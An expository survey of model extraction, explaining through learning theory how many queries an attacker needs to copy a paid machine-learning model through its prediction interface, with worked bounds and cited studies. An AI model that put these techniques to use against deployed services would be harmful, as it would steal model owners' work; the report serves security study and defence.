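# How many queries it takes to copy a machine-learning model through its interface

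## The extraction problem and what counts as a good copy

Model extraction, also called model stealing, means reconstructing a machine-learning model from its outputs on chosen inputs. Many companies train a model, keep its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on their own servers, and charge customers for each query. A customer sends in a photograph or a row of figures and gets a prediction back. Each prediction reveals a little about the function the model computes, so someone who collects enough of them may be able to work out that function, or train a second model to imitate it, without seeing the parameters or the training data.

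In *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023) found one early paper from 2005 and a literature that grew rapidly from 2016, reaching more than a hundred papers on attacks and defences by the time of their survey. The terminology is inconsistent. Researchers call the model under attack the "victim", "secret model" or "mentor", among other names, and the copy a "knockoff", "copycat" or "clone". In this report, the target model is the deployed model, and a substitute model is one trained on the target model's answers to imitate it.

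*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two reasons for copying a model. In theft, the copier wants a useful model without paying to develop one. In reconnaissance, the copier wants a stand-in on which to prepare other attacks, for instance by searching it for inputs that will fool the original. A copy that corrects the target's mistakes is fine for theft, but reconnaissance needs a copy that reproduces them. The number of queries needed therefore depends on what the copy has to be good at.

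### The extraction experiment

*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) defines the problem as an experiment with fixed rules. The learner knows from the start which set of functions, called the hypothesis class F, contains the target f, but not which member of F is the target. F might contain all linear classifiers in ten dimensions, or all decision trees with at most fifty nodes. The rules also specify an error function, Err, which measures how far a candidate copy is from f.

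The learner (a person or, more conveniently for the mathematics, an algorithm) then sends inputs one at a time to the oracle, which is just the target model seen from outside: x goes in, f(x) comes out. After at most q queries, the query budget, the learner outputs a function g. The run is a success if Err(g) ≤ ε. The learner extracts the class with error ε, budget q and confidence γ if

Pr[Err(g) ≤ ε] ≥ γ for every f in F,

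where the probability is over the learner's own random choices.

For example, let F contain all functions of the form f(x) = a₀ + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂, and let the oracle return the number f(x) itself. The query (0, 0) returns a₀. The queries (1, 0) and (0, 1) return a₀ + a₁ and a₀ + a₂, so subtracting a₀ from each gives a₁ and a₂. Three queries therefore suffice for every target in F, with ε = 0 and γ = 1. Chandrasekaran and colleagues use the same reasoning to extract a function of d input variables with d + 1 queries.

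Without the requirement "for every f in F", a learner could ignore the oracle, always output the same model, and count as perfect whenever the target happened to be that one. The requirement means that the number of queries depends on the hardest function in F. A particular deployed model may be much easier to copy, so the definition can overstate the queries needed. It can also understate the difficulty, because it assumes that the learner knows F. An outsider often doesn't know the architecture of a commercial neural network and has to guess F.

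### Queries, samples and computing time

Queries cost money, which is one reason to count them. In 2019, Amazon charged $0.0001 per online prediction, or ten cents per thousand. The query complexity of a class of models is the fewest queries with which some learner can copy any model in the class to within a stated error, with a stated probability of success.

Sample complexity is the older notion. It counts labelled examples, and in its original setting the examples arrive at random, so the learner has no say in them. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, stretch the term to cover chosen queries as well. They define it as the smallest n for which some strategy keeps the probability of an error of ε or more below a fixed δ, whatever the target and whatever the distribution of inputs. (Learning theorists write δ for the probability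 of failure, so δ = 1 − γ.)

Experimental papers mostly report a looser figure, the number of queries they used rather than the number the copy needed. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and recorded the largest number of queries each paper used. They warn that the experimenters chose this limit themselves. The copy may have stopped improving long before reaching it, so a paper that used 50,000 queries doesn't show that the copy needed that many.

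Copying a model with few queries can still take a long computation. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) gives an example from fairness audits, in which the auditor's queries compare a model's behaviour across groups of people. Finding a small set of such queries whose answers would identify the model is NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm for it stays fast as the problem grows. Checking the finished copy can also be hard. Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two neural networks compute the same function is NP-hard (at least as hard as the NP-complete problems), even for someone who has both sets of weights.

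### Who picks the inputs

Learning theory distinguishes three arrangements by how much control the learner has over its inputs. In passive learning, the learner receives labelled examples drawn at random from some distribution. In pool-based selection, it has a fixed collection of unlabelled inputs and chooses which to send to the oracle, usually based on earlier answers. In query synthesis, also called membership-query learning, it can make up any input, even one unlike anything that occurs in nature. Pool-based selection and query synthesis are both forms of active learning, as is a stream-based variant in which inputs arrive one at a time and the learner decides whether to query each as it arrives.

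Chandrasekaran and colleagues argue that query synthesis is the right model for extraction. A human annotator cannot sensibly label a picture of coloured static, but a prediction server returns a label anyway, and the learner can generate the static without knowing anything about the owner's data. They observe that the learner can run any query-synthesis algorithm against the server unchanged, so an algorithm that reaches error ε with probability 1 − δ in q queries is already an extraction procedure with budget q and confidence 1 − δ. Decades of theorems about active learning therefore also apply to copying models.

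The standard example of how much a learner gains by choosing its queries is one-dimensional. Each target in the class has a threshold t between 0 and 1 and returns 1 for inputs above t and 0 for the rest. The learner must estimate t to within ε = 0.001.

Suppose first that a passive learner receives inputs drawn uniformly at random from the interval and estimates t as the smallest input labeled 1. The estimate is off by more than 0.001 only when no example falls within 0.001 above t. With n examples, the probability of this is (1 − 0.001)ⁿ. At n = 1,000, which is 1/ε, the chance of failure is about 37%, and reducing it to 5% takes about 3,000 examples.

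A learner that chooses its inputs can use binary search. Let t be 0.37. The query 0.5 returns 1, so t lies below 0.5. Then 0.25 returns 0, 0.375 returns 1 and 0.3125 returns 0. After these four queries, t must lie between 0.3125 and 0.375. The hypotheses consistent with every answer so far make up the version space, and here each query cuts it in half. Narrowing the interval to a width of 0.001 takes ten queries, since log₂(1/0.001) is about 9.97. For a precision of one in a million, binary search needs twenty queries, while the passive learner needs millions of examples.

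Binary search takes ten queries, but someone who already knew t could prove its location to within 0.001 with two, one just below it and one just above. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) rates an extraction algorithm by the ratio of the queries it uses to the number an omniscient algorithm would need for the same target. By that kind of measure, binary search scores five here because it doesn't know t in advance.

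In one dimension, a pool would do nearly as well as synthesis, because a learner with several thousand unlabelled points can sort them and run the same search along the list. This doesn't carry over to two dimensions. Wang and Dughmi consider n inputs along a convex curve, such as a circle, and a target whose straight boundary cuts off exactly one of them. A learner confined to the n inputs gets the answer 0 until it queries that one. In the worst case this takes on the order of n queries, so selecting from the pool gives no better rate than random examples. A learner that can synthesize inputs can also query points outside the circle. The region beyond the boundary is tiny at the circle but widens farther out, so a well-placed query there can rule out a large share of the remaining directions at once. This reduces the number of queries from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

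Synthesis doesn't always help this much. If the target returns 1 on a single short interval of a line and 0 everywhere else, the learner has to search for the interval whether it uses a pool or makes up its inputs. In September 2026, Wang and Dughmi offered a conjecture about which classes behave like straight boundaries and which like intervals, but the question was still open.

### Three standards for a copy

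The experiment works with any error function, and Jagielski and colleagues describe three goals that one might put there.

The easiest goal is task accuracy, the probability that the copy g gives the correct answer on an input from the task's own data. Fidelity is the probability that g gives the same answer as the target f, right or wrong, on an input from some stated distribution. Functional equivalence requires g(x) = f(x) for every possible input x. On a test set, task accuracy is the share of inputs where g matches the true label, and fidelity is the share where g matches f.

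Three inputs are enough to pull them apart. Suppose the target is a spam filter, and it misses one piece of spam.

| Email | Correct answer | Target | Copy A | Copy B | Copy C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | spam | spam | spam | spam | fine |
| 2 | fine | fine | fine | fine | fine |
| 3 | spam | fine | spam | fine | spam |
| Task accuracy | | 2/3 | 3/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Fidelity | | | 2/3 | 3/3 | 1/3 |

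Copy A is a better spam filter than the target but imitates it less closely than copy B does. Copy C is exactly as accurate as the target but agrees with it on only one of the three emails. Copy B agrees with the target on all three but may disagree on a fourth, in which case it is not functionally equivalent.

Accuracy and fidelity constrain each other. If the target is right on a share a of the inputs and the copy on a share b, their fidelity can't exceed 1 − |a − b|, because they disagree wherever only one of them is right. It also can't fall below a + b − 1, the smallest possible share of inputs that both get right. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) reports the share that both get right as a separate measure, joint accuracy. Fidelity also includes the mistakes they share. In 2019 Jagielski and colleagues used a target that correctly classified 95.75% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a collection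 of small photographs in ten classes. One of their copies, made with 4,000 queries, got 93.29% right. Those two accuracies only narrow the copy's fidelity to between 89.04% and 97.54%, and they measured 93.99%.

Researchers have not agreed on which measures to report. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers in 2025, found no measure that all of them reported, and concluded that only a small fraction of the published attacks can be compared with one another.

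Fidelity should also be reported with the distribution of inputs used to measure it, because the same copy can score very differently on different inputs. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a clothing-image classifier on the classifier's answers, using different random seeds. The copies agreed with the target on 93.4% of ordinary test images, 67.1% of images altered to mislead the target, and 60.2% of random-noise images.

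### Why nobody recovers the exact weights

Functional equivalence is the most that queries can achieve. They can't determine the exact weights on the owner's server, because networks with different weights can compute the same function and so return the same output for every input. Jagielski and colleagues explain why this happens in networks built from rectified linear units, neurons that output their weighted input when it is positive and zero when it is negative.

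If a neuron outputs max(0, 2x) and the next layer multiplies the result by 3, the product is 6x for positive x and 0 otherwise. Changing the 2 to a 6 and the 3 to a 1 gives the same result. More generally, the network's output stays the same if such a neuron's incoming weights and constant term are multiplied by any positive number and its outgoing weights are divided by that number. Neurons within a layer can also be reordered if their connections move with them, so a layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 orderings that all compute the same thing. The network may also contain dead neurons, which never affect the output. The best a learner can do is find one of these many equivalent networks, which for any practical use is as good as the original.

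### Geometric error is not task error

Linear classifiers have a mild form of the same ambiguity. A linear classifier through the origin has a normal vector w, perpendicular to its boundary, and classifies x by the sign of w·x. Doubling w doesn't change any classification. Restricting the vectors to length 1 removes the ambiguity and makes it meaningful to measure the distance between the target's vector w and the copy's vector v. This distance, ‖w − v‖, is called the geometric error. If the angle between the vectors is θ, the geometric error is 2 sin(θ/2), which is very close to θ for small angles.

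Work on query synthesis often states its guarantees as a bound on the distance between the copy's parameters and the target's. *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting* (2016), for example, sets the goal as ‖w − v‖ < ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This measure suits a learner that invents its inputs and may not know what the target's customers send. But how often the copy and the target disagree in practice depends on the customers' inputs.

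The conversion is exact when the input distribution looks the same from every direction, like points spread evenly over a sphere. The disagreement is then θ/π, a fact that Kelner (2020) uses in *Learning Halfspaces With Membership Queries*. In the plane that contains w and v, each classifier's boundary is a line through the origin, and the two lines cross at angle θ. The classifiers disagree in two opposite wedges between the lines, which together cover 2θ of the full 2π. Since every direction is equally likely, the disagreement is 2θ/2π, or θ/π. An angle of 0.01 radians, a bit over half a degree, means disagreement on about 0.32% of inputs. *Testing Halfspaces over Rotation-Invariant Distributions* (2018) shows that θ/π is still an upper bound when both boundaries are the same distance away from the centre.

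How often the same two classifiers disagree depends on where the inputs fall. If 40% of the inputs fall in the two thin wedges, the classifiers disagree 40% of the time, even though the geometric error is still 0.01. If no inputs fall there, they never disagree. Likewise, in the threshold example, an error of 0.001 in position causes errors on 0.1% of the inputs only when the inputs are spread evenly over the interval.

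Gollakota, Klivans and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient Tester-Learner for Halfspaces*, note that researchers who assume well-behaved inputs often take the step from a small angle to close agreement for granted. When the distribution is unknown, they have to justify that step. They design tests, modelled on what a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution would produce, that a learner can run on a sample of inputs. If the sample passes, disagreement is guaranteed to be at most a constant times the angle θ. According to *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (2012), disagreement is also at least some constant times θ for a broad family of distributions, including Gaussians and uniform distributions over convex shapes, once they are put on a standard scale. For such inputs, a copy cannot agree closely with the target unless its angle is small.

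Wang and Dughmi point out that if a learner has no information about the inputs, an adversary could choose a distribution that puts all its weight on points the learner never queried. A bound on geometric error can therefore be turned into a bound on fidelity only if the learner has some unlabelled samples or some prior knowledge of where inputs come from.

### What comes back from a query

The form of the answer matters as well. Suppose an image classifier knows three classes, cat, dog and fox, and for some picture computes the raw outputs 2, 1 and 0. These raw outputs are the logits. To turn them into probabilities, the classifier raises e to the power of each and divides by the total, which gives roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The service can then reveal more or less of this, and Jagielski and colleagues list five possibilities:

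- a hard label: cat;
- the label and its score: cat, 0.67;
- the top k scores, here with k = 2: cat 0.67, dog 0.24;
- all the scores: 0.67, 0.24, 0.09;
- the logits: 2, 1, 0.

With three classes, anyone can work out the third score by subtracting the top two from 1, but with a thousand classes the top two leave most of the scores hidden. Logits contain more information than even the full list of probabilities, because logits of 12, 11 and 10 produce the same probabilities as logits of 2, 1 and 0.

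Some services have returned more than the list. In 2019 Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that Google and Microsoft returned the exact leaf of a decision tree at which the computation ended, and some attacks in the review by Oliynyk and colleagues rely on explanations that highlight the most influential parts of an image. Richer answers can sharply reduce the number of queries needed. Chandrasekaran and colleagues define extraction for the case where the server returns only the label. A hard label among K classes carries at most log₂ K bits of information, which is one bit for a spam filter and just under ten for a thousand-class classifier.

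## The number of queries any learner needs

Binary search located a threshold to within 0.001 in ten queries. Running more algorithms can't settle whether any method could do it in five, because the question covers every possible learner, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Counting the possible answers settles part of the question.

### Counting the answers

Suppose a learner sends T queries and each answer is 0 or 1. The answers make up a string of T bits, and only 2ᵀ such strings exist. If the learner makes no random choices, its first query is always the same, its second depends only on the first answer, and its final output depends only on the whole string. It can therefore output at most 2ᵀ different functions. (*Resource-bounded Dimension in Computational Learning Theory* (2010) uses the same step to limit how large a class can be if a learner can identify its members with few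 queries.) When the hypothesis class F has more than 2ᵀ members, the learner must get at least one of them wrong. Identifying every member of F exactly therefore takes

T ≥ log₂ |F|

queries, where |F| is the number of functions in the class.

Letting the learner make random choices barely reduces the number of queries it needs. Bshouty (2017), in *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries*, gives a lower bound of log₂ |F| − 1 for a learner that succeeds with probability at least 3/4. This is because, once its coin tosses are fixed, a learner with T queries can be right about at most 2ᵀ of the |F| possible targets. If the target is drawn uniformly at random from F, the learner therefore succeeds with probability at most 2ᵀ/|F|.

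Some learners come close to this limit. Bshouty's example comes from the Second World War, when the US authorities wanted to find the men with syphilis among those called up. In 1943 Robert Dorfman published the idea of mixing blood samples so that one test shows whether anyone in a group is infected. If ten of 100,000 men are infected, there are about 2¹⁴⁴ possible sets of infected men, so the counting bound is 145 tests. Testing everyone together, then half the men, then half of whichever half is positive, and so on, finds one infected man in about 18 tests, so finding all ten takes about 180.

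If each query has k possible answers, the learner can see at most kᵀ different sequences of answers, and the bound becomes log |F| / log k. Telling a million models apart takes at least 20 yes/no answers, but two answers may be enough if they come from a classifier with a thousand labels. When the answers are real numbers of unlimited precision, the bound disappears. Three queries recovered the linear function with three unknown coefficients, even though it came from an infinite class.

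No finite number of yes/no queries can exactly identify a threshold on the interval from 0 to 1, so for an infinite class like this one, the learner can only aim for a copy within some error ε. After T queries it still has at most 2ᵀ possible outputs, and every target must lie within ε of one of them. The smallest number of functions needed to cover the class this way is its covering number at error ε. If that number is M, the learner needs at least log₂ M queries.

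For thresholds, each output covers the targets within ε of it, a stretch of length 2ε. At ε = 0.001, covering the whole interval takes 500 outputs, and log₂ 500 is about 8.97, so any learner needs at least nine queries. Nine are enough, because after nine halvings the remaining interval is 1/512 wide and its midpoint is less than 0.001 from the target. The earlier search used a tenth query because it continued until the remaining interval was less than 0.001 wide. For linear classifiers through the origin in d dimensions, the covering bound grows roughly as (d − 1) log₂(1/ε), which the next section compares with actual query counts.

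### When the count is far too low

A password check returns 1 for a single input and 0 for everything else. Let the domain contain N inputs, and let F contain the N functions that each return 1 for exactly one input. The counting bound is log₂ N queries, but Angluin (1988) proves in *Queries and Concept Learning* that the number needed is N − 1.

Her proof uses an opponent who answers 0 to every query and chooses the target only afterward. Each 0 rules out only the function that is positive at the queried input. After N − 2 queries, two functions still fit all the answers, so a learner that stops there may output the wrong one. A 20-bit password therefore takes 1,048,575 queries, while the counting bound was 20. Guessing doesn't help much. If the password is random, q different queries followed by a guess succeed with probability (q + 1)/N, so a 95% chance of success takes about 95% of the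 full search.

Angluin's argument also works for any class that contains N functions whose positive regions all have the same pairwise overlap, as many ordinary model classes do. With n yes/no features, a rule that specifies whether each feature is present or absent is positive for exactly one combination of features. There are 2ⁿ such rules, and no two overlap. Decision trees of depth n and linear classifiers over yes/no features can express all of them, so copying a model from either class exactly takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 queries in the worst case. Neural networks can contain isolated spikes of the same kind.

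Copying the password class takes far fewer queries under fidelity than under functional equivalence. If inputs arrive uniformly at random, a copy that always returns 0 agrees with a 20-bit password check on all but about one input in a million, and building it takes no queries. Angluin shows that even when the distribution is unknown, random labelled examples are enough for an approximate copy, and that the number needed grows only linearly in n for a fixed error and failure probability. A password that turns up often enough to affect the copy's accuracy much will probably be among the examples.

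### When no query halves the version space

Each query splits the version space into the hypotheses that predict 0 and those that predict 1, and the answer eliminates one group. A learner can only count on eliminating the smaller group, so the best query splits the version space most evenly. If an even split is always available, as it is for thresholds, the learner reaches the counting bound. For passwords, every query separates a single hypothesis from all the other remaining hypotheses.

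A lopsided split means the survivors nearly agree about that input. If every available query gives a lopsided split, their majority vote predicts almost every answer. Let h be the function that returns this majority vote on each input. (For passwords, h returns 0 everywhere.) An answer that matches h eliminates few survivors, while one that contradicts h eliminates most of them. The question is therefore how many queries the learner needs either to get an answer that contradicts h or to confirm h on enough inputs that at most one hypothesis still fits.

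### Teaching dimension and extended teaching dimension

A teaching set for f is a set of inputs on which no other function in F gives all the same answers as f. A teacher who knows the target is f can use these inputs and their answers to prove it. *From Exact Learning to Computing Boolean Functions and Back Again* (Goschin, 2012) defines the teaching dimension of f as the size of its smallest teaching set, and the teaching dimension of F as the largest teaching dimension of any function in F.

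Every learner needs at least this many queries in the worst case. If the inputs it queried were not a teaching set for the target, some other member of F would give the same answers, and the learner would have to produce the same output for both.

The password class shows why this isn't enough. A teacher can reveal the password with one example, so the teaching dimension is 1, but the learner still needs N − 1 queries. If we add the function that is 0 everywhere, the teaching dimension rises to N, because the teacher has to show all N inputs to prove that no password exists. Goschin uses the same example and notes that the average over the functions in the class is only about 2, because only the all-zero function needs more than one example.

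The extended teaching dimension fixes the problem by also considering functions outside F. A specifying set for any function h on the domain is a set of inputs such that at most one member of F agrees with h on all of them. The extended teaching dimension, ETD(F), is the size of the smallest specifying set for whichever h makes that size largest. For passwords, the worst h is the all-zero function, which isn't in the class, and ruling out all but one password takes N − 1 inputs.

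Four classes of almost the same size show how far these numbers can differ.

| Class | Counting bound | Teaching dimension | Extended teaching dimension | Worst-case queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All functions on 10 inputs | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Thresholds at 1,024 positions | 10 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Passwords over 1,024 inputs | 10 | 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| The same passwords and the all-zero function | 11 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

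In each row the last column equals the larger of the counting bound and the extended teaching dimension. This isn't true of every class, but the two numbers do bracket the answer:

max(ETD(F), log₂ |F|) ≤ worst-case queries ≤ ETD(F) × log₂ |F|.

Only the ETD part of the lower bound needs an argument. Let h be a function whose smallest specifying set has the maximum size, ETD(F), and suppose the oracle answers each query x with h(x). After ETD(F) − 1 queries, the queried inputs cannot form a specifying set, so at least two members of F still fit the answers. Either could be the target, so the learner needs at least one more query.

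For the upper bound, the learner works in rounds. It computes the majority vote h of the surviving hypotheses, finds a smallest specifying set for h, and queries every input in that set. If all the answers match h, at most one hypothesis survives and the search ends. If some answer contradicts h, the learner eliminates at least half of the surviving hypotheses, since at least half of them agree with h on that input. Each round takes at most ETD(F) queries, and log₂ |F| rounds are enough.

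Bshouty proves a slightly better upper bound, which goes back to Moshkov and to Hegedüs (1995). The learner first looks for a query that splits the survivors reasonably evenly, and uses a specifying set only if no such query exists. A contradiction then eliminates far more than half of them. This saves a factor of about log₂ ETD(F), and Moshkov constructed classes for which no further improvement of this kind is possible. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) traces the extended teaching dimension to Hegedüs and to *How many queries are needed to learn?* (Hellerstein, Pillaipakkamnatt and colleagues, 1996). The 1996 paper characterized the classes that a learner can identify with a polynomial number of queries. *Queries Revisited* (Angluin, 2001) lists eight related dimensions that researchers have used to bound the number of queries.

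The same strategy works when a query has more than two possible answers. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* replaces the majority vote at each input with the most common answer, and queries only the input in the specifying set where an answer is guaranteed to eliminate the most hypotheses. The total number of queries is again about the extended teaching dimension times the logarithm of the class size.

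These are all worst-case numbers, and the worst case may be rare. Goschin collects earlier results on linear classifiers over n yes/no features. Their teaching dimension is of order 2ⁿ in the worst case, but its average over all such classifiers lies between n + 1 and n². With 20 features, that means about a million examples in the worst case and at most 400 on average. A learner's average may be higher than a teacher's, because the learner has to find the useful inputs itself. Still, the result suggests that the exponential bounds come from unusual targets.

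### Asking about a whole hypothesis

Learning theorists also study a more powerful kind of query, the equivalence query, in which the learner proposes an entire function. The answer either confirms that the function is the target or gives a counterexample, an input on which the two differ.

Angluin shows that a learner allowed to propose any function needs at most log₂ |F| equivalence queries. It proposes the majority vote of the remaining hypotheses, so every counterexample eliminates at least half of them. For passwords, one query is enough, because the learner can propose the all-zero function, whose only possible counterexample is the password. If the learner may propose only members of F, it again needs N − 1 queries, because the opponent can return each proposed password as the counterexample.

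Learners can also mix the two kinds of query. For such learners, *Bounds in Query Learning* (2019) gives an upper bound of log₂ |F| times the consistency dimension, the number of inputs that is enough to show that any function the learner isn't allowed to propose is not in F. The consistency dimension plays much the same role as the extended teaching dimension.

A prediction service answers only ordinary queries, so the learner has to imitate equivalence queries. In Angluin's method, the learner draws random inputs, sends them to the service, and compares the answers with its proposal's. Any input on which they disagree is a counterexample. If there is none, the learner accepts the proposal. A proposal that is wrong on more than a share ε of inputs passes q such tests with probability at most (1 − ε)^q.

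The learner may make many proposals and each could pass by luck, so later ones need more tests. If the i-th proposal faces

qᵢ = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

random inputs, a bad one passes with probability at most δ/2ⁱ, and these probabilities add up to no more than δ. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first proposal needs 369 test inputs and the tenth needs 993.

Imitating an equivalence query therefore takes a number of queries proportional to 1/ε, which can cancel the benefit of needing only a logarithmic number of proposals. The guarantee is also weaker, because it promises high fidelity only on the distribution the learner sampled. For example, a copy of a 20-bit password check that always outputs zero will almost certainly pass random tests, because they almost never include the password.

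A learner that needs an exact copy can check each proposal on a fixed set of inputs that would expose any difference from the other members of F. By Bshouty's calculation, this turns an algorithm that uses m ordinary queries and e equivalence queries into one that uses m + es ordinary queries, where s is the size of the largest such test set. For passwords together with the all-zero function, s is N, so the method saves no queries.

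### How disagreement shrinks

For infinite classes, theorists need a measure of size other than the number of functions. A class shatters a set of inputs if its members produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s on them. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, is the size of the largest set the class shatters. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, since no threshold returns 1 at one point and 0 at a point further right. Linear classifiers through the origin in d dimensions have VC dimension d.

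A learner that wants to be right on a whole shattered set must query every input in it, because the answers on the other inputs never determine the answer on one it skipped. With random examples, the VC dimension also governs how many labels are enough. For linear classifiers, Chandrasekaran and colleagues quote the classic result that this number is of order (d/ε) log(1/ε) + (1/ε) log(1/δ). Passwords have VC dimension 1, which fits how easily a learner can approximate them but does not indicate how many queries an exact copy needs.

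A learner with plenty of unlabelled inputs can learn without querying most of them. It draws inputs at random and queries one only if the hypotheses consistent with earlier answers disagree about its label. If they agree, the label is already determined. The number of queries this saves depends on the disagreement coefficient, usually written θ.

The disagreement coefficient θ is calculated from the hypotheses that differ from the target on at most a share r of inputs. For each r, we take the probability that at least two of these hypotheses disagree on a random input, and divide it by r. θ is the largest value of this ratio over all r of at least ε.

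For a threshold with uniform inputs, the hypotheses within r of the target are the thresholds up to r to its left or right. They disagree only inside a stretch of width 2r, so θ is 2. Now suppose that the survivors all lie within r of the target. A random input then needs a query with probability at most θr. Halving r takes roughly d/r random inputs, where d is the VC dimension, and about θd of these need a query. Getting down to ε takes log₂(1/ε) halvings, so the total is around

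θ d log(1/ε)

queries, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. If θ stays small as ε shrinks, this is an exponential improvement on the 1/ε of random examples.

The disagreement coefficient can be large, and it can vary between targets in the same class. Suppose the target returns 1 on an interval of width w and 0 elsewhere, with inputs uniform between 0 and 1. Once r exceeds w, the hypotheses within r of the target include tiny intervals at every position, so some of them disagree on any given input. The coefficient is then about 1/w, which is a small constant for a wide interval but reaches 1/ε when the width is about ε.

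Synthesizing queries doesn't avoid this problem. The learner can query 1/2, then 1/4 and 3/4, then the odd eighths, and so on until some answer is 1. Two binary searches then find the endpoints. At ε = 0.001, an interval of width 0.2 takes about twenty queries. An interval of width 0.002 may take more than five hundred, nearly all of them to find a point inside it. Dasgupta showed in 2005 that the number of labels an active learner needs can range from the order of log(1/ε) to the order of 1/ε, depending on the target. A single query complexity for a class can therefore be a poor estimate for a particular model.

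Hanneke and Yang's star number describes the worst case when nothing is known about the distribution. It is the largest m for which the class contains a function f₀ and m other functions that each differ from f₀ on exactly one of m inputs, a different one each time. As in the password problem, a learner that can query only those inputs and skips one can't tell f₀ from the function that differs there. If all m inputs are equally likely, choosing the wrong function gives an error of 1/m. The number of queries is therefore at least of the order of the star number or 1/ε, whichever is smaller. *Efficient Active Auditing* adapts this proof to queries that compare a model's predictions across groups of people. Wang and Dughmi's points on a circle form such an arrangement for every m, so linear classifiers in two dimensions have an infinite star number, although the bound doesn't apply to a learner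 that can query points off the circle.

### When no model in the class fits

So far we have assumed that the target belongs to F, but this may not hold if the learner guesses the wrong architecture. Let ν be the share of inputs on which the best member of F disagrees with the target, and suppose the learner wants a copy with error at most ν + ε.

The logarithmic bounds then break down. In the worst case an active learner needs on the order of

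d ν²/ε²

queries, where d is again the VC dimension. A rough construction shows where this comes from. Imagine d regions that together contain about 2ν of the inputs. Inside each region the answers look like tosses of a slightly biased coin, and F contains only functions that are constant there. The best choice for each region is its more common answer, but even that is wrong almost half the time, which gives a total error of about ν.

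If the bias is about ε/ν, choosing the less common answer in most of the regions adds about ε to the error. Detecting a bias of size b takes about 1/b² queries, so the learner needs about ν²/ε² queries in each of the d regions, or dν²/ε² in total. Only a fraction of about 2ν of a passive learner's random examples fall in these regions, so it needs on the order of dν/ε² examples.

With d = 10, ν = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the active learner needs about 250 queries and the passive one about 5,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Reducing ε to 0.001 raises these to 25,000 and 500,000. Choosing queries still reduces the number needed by a factor of about 1/ν, here 20, but both numbers now grow a hundredfold when ε shrinks tenfold.

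The construction also works for a target that always gives the same answer to the same question, as deployed models often do. The coin is tossed once for every input, and the results never change. As long as the domain is so large that the learner rarely repeats an input, each new answer is as unpredictable as a fresh toss. Real models may not look anything like this near their boundaries. The bound applies to the worst target with a given ν, and an actual target may disagree with F in a much more regular way.

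A learner can reduce ν by assuming a richer class. This usually raises d, so it exchanges one cost for another.

### Few queries, but which ones?

To use a bound on the number of queries, a learner must be able to work out which queries to send. In principle, a recursion finds the best plan for a finite class F. For each possible first query x, it splits F into the functions that return 0 at x and those that return 1, finds the best plan for each part, and takes the longer of the two. The best first query is the one for which this longer plan is shortest. Following every branch takes exponential time, and Bshouty reports that Hyafil and Rivest proved that finding the optimal number of queries is NP-complete.

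An obvious shortcut is a greedy learner, which at every step sends the query that splits the remaining hypotheses most evenly. Suppose the best plan uses Q queries. Some query must then eliminate at least about a 1/Q share of the hypotheses whatever the answer, since otherwise Q queries couldn't eliminate all but one. The greedy learner finds a query at least this good at every step, so after ℓ steps at most |F|(1 − 1/Q)^ℓ hypotheses remain. This bound falls to about one when ℓ reaches Q ln |F|.

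The greedy plan is therefore at most about ln |F| times as long as the best one. Bshouty notes that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a noticeably better factor unless P = NP. Dasgupta proved in 2004 that if every hypothesis is equally likely, the greedy learner's expected number of queries is at most 4 ln |F| times the lowest possible.

These guarantees are looser than "near-optimal" suggests. For a million hypotheses, ln |F| is about 13.8, so even if the best plan needs only 20 queries, the fewest possible under the counting bound, the worst-case guarantee only limits the greedy plan to about 276. On thresholds, greedy selection is binary search and needs no more queries than the best plan.

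A bigger obstacle is that the greedy method has to go through every surviving hypothesis. A small network with 1,000 weights of eight bits each has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. The counting bound is at most 8,000 yes/no queries, which is feasible, but there are too many settings to list. Angluin makes the same point about majority votes and describes an exception, where the targets are logical formulas that require several short clauses to hold at once, each with at most k terms. The learner begins with every possible clause and deletes those that a counterexample violates. The remaining formula always equals the majority vote of the surviving hypotheses, so the learner never has to list them.

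Hellerstein and colleagues show that it would be hard to prove this obstacle unavoidable. They consider classes that satisfy a technical condition they call honesty. Showing that a learner could identify one of these classes with polynomially many membership and equivalence queries, but not in polynomial time, would prove P ≠ NP, which has been an open problem for decades. This is because a learner able to solve certain hard search problems instantly could work out its queries quickly, and those problems would be easy if P = NP.

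The 2026 hardness result in *Efficient Active Auditing* concerns a narrower task. The learner has a list of candidate models and a list of permitted comparison queries, and must choose in advance at most B queries whose answers would distinguish every pair of candidates. The proof starts from minimum test cover, an NP-complete problem in which one must find a few tests, from a given set, that together distinguish every pair of diseases. Each disease becomes a candidate model and each test becomes a query, so a fast method for choosing the queries would also solve minimum test cover quickly.

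The paper's theorem is that recovering the model is NP-hard, but the proof covers only the choice of a short list of queries in advance. A learner that chooses each query based on earlier answers may need far fewer. For example, telling 1,024 thresholds apart with a list fixed in advance takes all 1,023 points between them, while binary search takes ten queries. The result also doesn't rule out efficient recovery by a learner with a larger query budget. Given the same two lists, the learner can build a query list in polynomial time by repeatedly adding the query that separates the most pairs of candidates not yet separated. The resulting list is at most about 2 ln |F| times as long as the shortest one.

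## Query synthesis for linear classifiers and decision trees

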